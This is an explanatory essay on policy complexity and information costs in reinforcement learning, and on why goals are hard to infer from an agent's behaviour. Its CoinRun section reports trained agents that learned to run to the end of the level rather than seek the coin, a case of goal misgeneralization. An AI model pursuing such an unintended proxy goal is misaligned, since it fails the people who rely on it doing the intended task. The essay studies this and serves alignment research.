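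Dong and colleagues prove that, for any policy built from straight-line pieces, the number of pieces needed to earn 92% of the best reward grows exponentially with H, so a network of fixed depth would have to be very large. An agent can avoid needing such a large network by storing the simple rules of the world and using them to plan. Planning k steps ahead can give it a policy with about 2ᵏ times as many pieces as its stored value function.

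*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) gives an example in which the best action is hard to compute. The state contains a logical formula. On the first move, the agent can give up and receive 0.5, or it can try to make the formula true by setting its variables one at a time. It earns 1 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. Small circuits of fixed depth can compute the reward and the effect of each action. But choosing the best first move requires working out whether any setting makes the formula true. This problem is NP-complete, so most computer scientists doubt that any efficient method solves every case. Yet the first move has only two options, so the policy's complexity at that move is at most 1 bit. If 99% of the formulas can be made true, the best policy's complexity there is 0.08 bits.

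In another of Feng and Zhong's worlds, the agent evaluates a circuit of logic gates, computing one gate at each step, and earns a reward if the final gate outputs 1. Here a small circuit can compute the reward, the rules and also the best policy. Suppose there are 256 gates, numbered so that each gate's inputs come before it. The agent can then compute them in order, taking a different action in each of the 256 steps, so its policy complexity over those steps is 8 bits. This easily computed policy uses far more information per decision than the one that requires solving an NP-complete problem.

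An optimal policy can also be simple when its value function is hard to compute. *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2023) gives an example with a row of bits. Each action flips two bits, and the agent earns a reward when all of them are 0, which it can achieve only if the number of ones is even. Computing a state's value therefore requires finding the parity of the row, for which circuits of fixed depth need exponential size. But the agent can act optimally without knowing the parity, by flipping any two ones.

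These constructions prove that such worlds exist, but they don't show that they are common. Dong and colleagues found complex value functions in a fair share of randomly generated worlds with simple rules, though. Zhu and colleagues found that small networks fitted the rewards and dynamics of five simulated robots more accurately than they fitted the value functions. Both findings concern values, so they are only indirect evidence about policies. Dong and colleagues also point out that a world's rules can be much more complex than its value function if the reward depends only on a simple part of the state.

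### Where the goal is

Two equally simple goals can require very different amounts of information in the same world. Archer and colleagues calculated the total information that an agent uses to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid. The agent uses 5.42 bits to get from a corner to a goal at the centre, but 1.42 bits to get from the centre to a goal at that corner, although both routes take four moves.

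Archer and colleagues attribute the difference to the walls, which stop an agent from overshooting a corner. The agent's overall mix of moves also matters. An agent heading for the bottom right-hand corner only needs to go right or down, and either works until it reaches an edge. An agent heading for the centre may start on any side of it and needs all four directions, so each direction is less common overall and has a higher policy cost. The difference of 4 bits is 1 bit for each of the four moves.

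The walls are more useful when the agent must act on little information about its position. An agent that chooses at random between right and down, without checking where it is, will eventually reach the corner, because bumping into a wall only loses time. No equally simple policy reliably leads to the centre. If the agent lost extra reward for hitting a wall, the advantage of the corners would shrink or reverse. How much information the agent uses to reach a given square therefore depends on the walls and on the penalty for hitting them, although neither is part of the goal.

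### The coin at the end of the level

So far, we have known the objective and calculated the bits. An analyst who studies a trained agent instead has to work out the objective. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known example. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right. When they moved it elsewhere, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

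On the training levels, getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end are the same event, so the two objectives give every policy the same return. They therefore have the same best policies and the same reward-complexity frontier, and no measurement of policy complexity on those levels can distinguish them.

The agents' reward estimates suggested a third possible objective, which was to reach the end wall. Their networks had one part that chose actions and another that estimated future reward. The estimate was highest near the wall, and whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference. But when Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there.

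An analyst can separate these objectives by measuring how much information the action A gives about the coin's position C once everything else on the screen, E, is known. This quantity is I(C;A|E). In the training levels, E already determines C, so I(C;A|E) is zero even for an agent that is looking for the coin. The analyst therefore has to redraw each screen with the coin in several places, run the network on every version, and compare the action probabilities.

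Suppose the coin is equally likely to be on the agent's left or right, and the agent can only move left or right. The mutual information between states and actions is then 1 bit for an agent that seeks the coin and 0 bits for one that always runs right. It is also 1 bit for an agent that flees the coin, so the analyst must check whether the agent moves toward the coin or away from it.

This test would be more direct than counting coins, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) found that a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a simple program that kept moving right regardless of its input got it in 55.50%. They think the small difference may be because the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared their trained agents with an agent that treats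 the coin as invisible, and found that the trained agents missed the coin somewhat less often. This suggests that the trained agents' actions may depend slightly on the coin, which measuring I(C;A|E) could confirm or rule out.

A small change in training can have a large effect on the objective an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that agents pursued the coin much more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. These changes may barely affect policy complexity during training, because it is an average over states and rare behaviour contributes little to it.

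Choosing between the two objectives also takes very little information. Armstrong and colleagues built an agent that inferred two possible rewards from training and from unrewarded exploration of the new levels. A person then gave a single bit of feedback, picking the right reward by choosing between two images. After further training on that reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

### Related goals in one world

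When the coin is placed randomly, an agent that always runs right uses less information about the state than one that seeks the coin, and it arguably has a simpler goal. In a given environment, a goal that refers to more features of the state often requires actions that depend on more features. This is the best argument for treating low policy complexity as evidence of a simple goal.

The complexity of an objective only loosely predicts how much information its policy uses. Suppose an agent stands where four corridors meet. A coin and a gem are each placed independently at the end of a random corridor, and a light is equally likely to be green or red. Always taking the first corridor uses 0 bits, and always going to the coin uses 2. Going to the coin when the light is green and to the gem when it is red is a more elaborate goal, but it also uses 2 bits, because a choice among four actions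 can carry at most 2 bits. An analyst would have to measure the dependence on the light separately. Given the positions of the coin and gem, the action carries no information about the light if the agent always seeks the coin, and 0.75 bits if it follows the more elaborate goal, because the two objects are in different corridors three-quarters of the time.

Low policy complexity can rule out frequent success at some goals, but it is weaker evidence that an agent's goal is simple. If succeeding at a goal 90% of the time requires at least 1 bit per decision, an agent that uses 0.3 bits per decision on the same states can't be succeeding that often, though it might still be pursuing the goal badly.

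To infer from a low-information policy that the goal is simple, the analyst also needs to know how often simple and elaborate goals have such policies in that world. Suppose 80% of the simple goals on a list and 40% of the elaborate ones do. Finding a low-information policy then doubles the odds that the goal is simple, which is useful but weak evidence. In Harwood and colleagues' random environments, the two percentages would be equal, so the odds wouldn't change.

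In a small world, the analyst can find the percentages by solving for the best policy under each goal. The percentages depend on which goals are listed. In Archer and colleagues' grid, the location of a goal can change policy complexity almost fourfold, so a fair comparison would include simple and elaborate goals in similar places.

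## Can we tell why an agent uses little state information?

Low policy complexity is evidence about an agent's goal only if the agent follows roughly the best policy for that goal. But an agent's actions may carry little information about the state for several reasons:

- The agent makes random errors.
- It has a limited capacity for state information, or pays a price for using it.
- Its task requires little information, even for perfect performance.
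- Its incentives are too weak to make more information worthwhile, or it hasn't finished learning.
- It responds to something that the analyst left out of the state.

More than one of these causes may apply, and I(S;A) alone isn't enough to tell them apart. An analyst also has to look at the agent's reward, its errors, and how its behaviour changes when conditions change.

### Three agents at a quarter of a bit

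Suppose three agents each use 0.25 bits per decision in the two-state matching task, where an action earns 1 if it matches the state and 0 otherwise. For the first two, the rare state comes up 20% of the time. The first, the limited agent, follows the best policy possible at 0.25 bits. The second, the noisy agent, makes mistakes equally often in both states. The third agent always matches the state, but its rare state comes up only 4.2% of the time, so its actions can't carry much information about the state.

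| | Limited agent | Noisy agent | Faultless agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of the rare state | 20% | 20% | 4.2% |
| Policy complexity (bits) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average reward | 0.90 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Errors in the common state | 1.6% | 15% | 0% |
| Errors in the rare state | 44% | 15% | 0% |
| Frequency of the rare action | 12.5% | 29% | 4.2% |

The limited agent is on the reward-complexity frontier, while the noisy agent earns 0.05 less than the maximum reward possible at its complexity. The limited agent mostly errs by taking the common action in the rare state. Four-fifths of the noisy agent's errors are the reverse, taking the rare action in the common state, because it is in the common state more often.

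The apparently noisy agent may be responding to something the analyst didn't record. Suppose a light is red on a random 15% of decisions, and the agent takes the wrong action whenever it is red. The table would look the same. But if the analyst added the light to the state, the policy would be deterministic and its complexity would be 0.87 bits. An analyst can look for such hidden causes by showing the agent exactly the same input several times, or by checking whether any other recorded feature predicts its errors.

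### Changing the conditions

In a symmetric task, the limited and noisy agents could behave identically, so an analyst needs a task with unequal state frequencies or a change in conditions to tell them apart. The next table shows how two kinds of limited agent and two kinds of noisy agent respond if the two states become equally common, or if the rewards double instead. One noisy agent errs at a fixed rate, and the other follows ordinary softmax, which makes fewer errors when more is at stake.

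| Agent | Accuracy with equally common states | Bits with equally common states | Bits with doubled rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited by a constant price per bit | 90% | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Limited by a fixed capacity | 79% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noisy, with a fixed rate of slips | 85% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Noisy, following softmax | 85% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Faultless | 100% | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Changing the state frequencies distinguishes the faultless agent from the others, and a per-bit penalty from a fixed capacity. Doubling the rewards distinguishes the two kinds of noise, but it doesn't distinguish an agent with a per-bit penalty from one that follows softmax, because both use more information. Experiments in which people used more bits for larger rewards are therefore evidence against a fixed capacity, but they don't establish a per-bit penalty. The direction of the errors is better evidence, because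 with doubled rewards the agent with the penalty still makes most of its errors in the rare state, while the softmax agent is wrong about 3% of the time in both states.

Giving an agent more time to respond should help if it is still gathering or decoding information when it acts, but shouldn't change its behaviour if the task requires no more information. Extra time may also reduce errors caused by hurried movements, so this test has the same weakness as raising the stakes.

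These predictions assume that the agent can adapt. A trained network with fixed weights keeps the same action probabilities for a given state, however often that state comes up. To test the predictions, researchers would have to retrain the network or compare networks trained with different state frequencies.

They can, however, lower a network's sampling temperature without retraining it. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two actions. The noisy agent's accuracy would rise from 85% to 97% in both states, while the limited agent's accuracy in the rare state would rise only from 56% to 62%. At zero temperature, both agents would always be right, because each already favours the correct action in both states. But lowering the temperature can reduce policy complexity as well as raise it. An agent penalised slightly more for using state information might be right only 44% of the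 time in the rare state. At zero temperature, it would always take the common action, and its complexity would fall from 0.18 bits to zero.

If the agent hasn't finished learning, further training should raise both complexity and reward. If complexity has levelled off, the task may require no more state information, or training may penalize using more. The incentive to learn may also be too weak, as it was for the language-model agents whose reasoning stopped depending on its input.

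Developers can weaken this incentive by accident. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) studies classifiers whose engineers adjust the loss function, the penalty for errors in training, to reflect which mistakes matter most to people. The adjustment gives the classifier the right incentive when it chooses a label, but can reduce its incentive to learn to tell cases apart. In two applications, the paper found that training with an unadjusted loss and correcting the predictions afterwards would be better.

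### Position or distance in schizophrenia

People with schizophrenia tend to be less willing to make an effort for rewards. Gershman and Lai asked whether this reflects a different trade-off between reward and information or a failure to make the trade-off well. A different trade-off would put patients lower on the same frontier as healthy people, while a failure would put them farther below it.

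A reanalysis used data from 49 patients and 36 healthy volunteers who learned by trial and error which of three keys went with each image. Each person completed 13 blocks of two to six images each. The patients had lower policy complexity on average. They also fell farther short of the frontier, especially in blocks with more images.

The groups therefore differed in both complexity and distance from the frontier, but the two differences were related. In both groups, people with lower complexity fell farther below the frontier, with correlations of −0.62 for the volunteers and −0.61 for the patients. With a penalty for extra parameters, a single curve described the relation between reward and complexity in the two groups better than separate curves did. Patients were mostly lower on this shared curve, which lay below the frontier, and they earned about as much as volunteers with the same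 complexity.

Gershman and Lai suggest that some of the patients' insensitivity to reward may be a preference rather than an impairment. If so, clinicians would have less reason to try to change it. But both patients and healthy people fall below the frontier, which suggests that they could earn more without using more information.

To explain the gap, Gershman and Lai fitted a learning model with a penalty on policy cost. In the fitted model, patients had a lower β, so they gave less weight to reward relative to information. They also adjusted their policies more after each outcome, and people who adjusted more had larger gaps. Gershman and Lai conclude that poor learning can explain the distance from the frontier. However, the model learned more slowly than the participants did and didn't reproduce the growth of the gap with the number of images. Earlier studies had not found larger adjustments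 in schizophrenia, and some had found smaller ones.

Slower learning could also partly explain the patients' lower complexity, because the analysis included choices people made while still finding the right keys. Even someone with a perfect memory would make one wrong guess per image on average, which is 7% to 11% of choices because each image appeared only 9 to 15 times. Patients took longer to learn, which would lower both their reward and their complexity even if using state information took them no more effort than it took the other group. A better test of their preferences would be to train both groups to the same accuracy and then vary the rewards.

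The experiment also couldn't distinguish a fixed capacity from a fixed trade-off between reward and complexity. A model with a constant β fitted better than one that adjusted β to reach a fixed capacity. But at the levels of complexity people reached, the best β was almost the same for every number of images, so the two models made nearly the same predictions.

### Could any cost of information explain the choices?

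The frontier is based on a cost of information that depends on I(S;A), but an agent may be trading reward against a different cost. *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2015) gives a test that doesn't assume a particular form for the cost. It applies to an agent that chooses what to learn about the state, then acts on what it has learned. The agent's choices can be consistent with some cost of information only if they meet two conditions.

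One condition, called No Improving Action Switches, is that the agent couldn't earn more by replacing one action with another every time it would have taken the first. The noisy agent in the table meets it. When that agent takes the rare action, the state is rare 58% of the time, so the rare action is still the better choice. If it made errors 27% of the time, the state would be rare only 40% of the time when it took the rare action, and it would earn more by taking the common action instead. That switch would require no further information, so no cost of information could explain the agent's failure to make it.

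The other condition, No Improving Attention Cycles, requires that an agent can't raise its total expected reward across several tasks by swapping its ways of paying attention between them. Suppose an agent is right 80% of the time for a prize of 2 and 90% of the time for a prize of 1. Its expected rewards add up to 2.5, but swapping the two levels of accuracy would give 2.6. The total cost of information would stay the same, because the agent would still use each way of paying attention once, so the original choices can't have been optimal, whatever the cost function. When only the prize varies in a task like this, the condition requires that accuracy never falls as the prize rises.

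Such comparisons also put limits on the cost. In the experiment with 100 red and blue balls, people were more accurate when the prize was a 40% chance of winning than when it was a 5% chance. The published figures in Caplin and colleagues imply that the cost of this extra accuracy was equivalent to about 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points of the chance of winning. If the cost were lower, people should have been just as accurate for the small prize, and if it were higher, they should have been no more accurate for the large one. This calculation treats many people's combined choices as one person's.

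The test rules out some explanations of an agent's choices but leaves many others, so passing it doesn't show that the agent literally has an information cost. For example, the noisy agent passes on a single task even if its errors are slips of the hand, because an agent whose only sensor is wrong 15% of the time could make the same choices.

### When the rewards are unknown too

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's rewards from its behaviour, usually by assuming that the agent maximises some reward, perhaps with random errors. This assumption can be badly misleading if the agent is limited. Suppose an analyst assumes that the limited agent follows ordinary softmax with β = ln 9. From the agent's choices, the analyst would conclude that matching the common state is worth 1.89 and matching the rare state is worth 0.11, when both are actually worth 1.

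In *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior*, Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak (2019) allowed for costly attention. They first tested whether any combination of rewards and information costs fit the data, then estimated both. They applied the method to groups of about 3,500 YouTube viewers, with a video's popularity as the state and the number and tone of the comments as the action. Most groups passed the test, and the estimated rewards suggested that viewers preferred to comment on popular videos. But popular videos have more viewers who could comment, so the apparent preference may partly reflect audience size.

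Such methods usually give ranges. Krishnamurthy (2025) explains in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that many utility functions, or scales of how much consumers value each outcome, fit the same purchases. The theory assumes that people prefer more to less, which excludes a constant utility function. An analyst who applies Caplin and Dean's test without knowing the rewards must also exclude constant rewards, since they fit any behaviour.

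*Interacting Large Language Model Agents* (2024) uses the same kind of test to estimate the utilities of language-model agents. It compares the attention mechanism inside these models, which determines how much each part of the text affects the processing of the others, to human attention, which takes effort. This comparison isn't evidence that the models trade off reward against information. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results of such tests on language models vary with the prompt, model, version and subject, and warns against treating them as evidence of a stable utility function.

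### Goals and flaws in pursuing them

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state a theorem about a deeper problem with inferring goals from behaviour. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the agent's biases and limits. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R).

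For any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the reward is. So an observer who knows the whole policy still can't infer the goal from it without assuming something about the planner.

A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both the planner and the reward. Three strange explanations are then about as short as any explanation can be:

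- The agent has no preferences, and its planner always produces the observed policy.
- The agent gets a reward for exactly the action it takes in each state, and maximises that reward perfectly.
- The agent gets a penalty for exactly those actions, and its planner always picks the worst action.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to produce the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the policy's shortest description. Each of the strange explanations consists of that description and a few extra instructions. A sensible explanation of a person would also have to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, although they don't prove it. For an agent as simple as the limited one, a sensible explanation may be just as short as a strange one, but then simplicity wouldn't favor either.

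Favoring simpler explanations doesn't even let us tell whether the agent wants something or wants to avoid it. If a planner and a reward explain a policy, so does the opposite reward with a planner that reverses the reward's sign before using it. The second explanation is hardly longer than the first. Someone who relied on the wrong one to help the agent could seriously harm it.

The penalty on information is itself an example of this ambiguity. With natural logarithms, the agent's objective is V − I(S;A)/β. Since I(S;A) = H(A) − H(A|S), and −H(A) is the average of ln P(a), this is the same as

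V + (1/β) × average of ln P(a) + (1/β) × H(A|S)

The same formula therefore describes an agent that can use state information freely but likes its habitual actions and some variety in each state. In each state of the 0.8 and 0.2 task, the limited agent has the same action probabilities as a softmax agent that also has β = ln 9 but gets 0.89 more intrinsic reward from the common action than from the rare one.

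### Evidence beyond a single policy

Interventions can distinguish some of these explanations. If the two states become equally common, an agent penalized for using state information will be right 90% of the time in both, once it has adapted. An agent with a fixed preference for the formerly common action will still be right 98.4% of the time in one state and 56% in the other. But if the second agent's preference changes to favor whatever it does most, the two agents will keep behaving identically because they have the same objective, so no experiment on their choices can distinguish them.

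The reason matters to someone who wants to help the agent, though not to someone who only wants to predict its behaviour. An agent that finds it an effort to get information would benefit from an easier way to get it, whereas one that likes its habits might prefer to keep them. Liu and colleagues met a similar problem when they had to assume a value for how much people enjoy being right before they could estimate the mental effort that information requires.

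Interventions also don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a strange enough planner could produce any pattern of responses to them. An analyst has to assume, for example, that the goal stays the same when the rewards or state frequencies change. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions about likely goals and roughly rational behaviour "normative assumptions", and argue that people must share some of them because people often agree about what others want.

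Developers know the rewards used to train a system, which removes one of the unknowns. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2025), in *Modeling Machine Learning*, used this advantage to study a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia from chest X-rays. They trained it with three loss functions that gave pneumonia cases weights of 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, and other cases the remaining weight. At a weight of 0.99, the best score for an X-ray with a 50% chance of pneumonia is 0.99. Someone who didn't know the loss function would mistake this appropriate score for extreme overconfidence.

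Caplin, Martin and Marx found that the network's scores were close to the best ones given what it had learned, but what it learned depended on the loss function. Under all three loss functions, the network trained with a weight of 0.7 had learned the most useful information. This counts against the idea that training always selects the best from a fixed set of ways to learn. The results fit a model in which learning has a cost, but the differences were small. Training with the highest weight instead of the lowest raised the loss by less than half a per cent, and only 53% of the resampled data sets met the condition for costly learning exactly.

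The "cost" in this model stands for anything that made training behave as if it penalised some ways of learning more than others. This includes imperfect optimisation, and it need not involve a real use of computing power. Even when we know the rewards, we know only what training favoured. The CoinRun agents, for example, were rewarded for reaching the coin but learned to run to the end of the level.

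Researchers can also train a small classifier to read the state from the activity of each layer of the agent's network. If the classifier fails at every layer, the network probably isn't taking in the state or is discarding it early. If it succeeds even at the last layers, the network has the information, and the low complexity arises when the agent chooses an action. A classifier may detect information that the network never uses, so researchers should also record the network's activity in one state, copy it into the network during a run in another state, and see whether the action changes.

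The same method can find features that the analyst left out of the state, such as the red light. It can also show whether a network has a constant bias towards the action it takes most often, separate from its response to the state. But it can't show whether that bias reflects a preference for the action or a way to save information, because either could produce the same computation.
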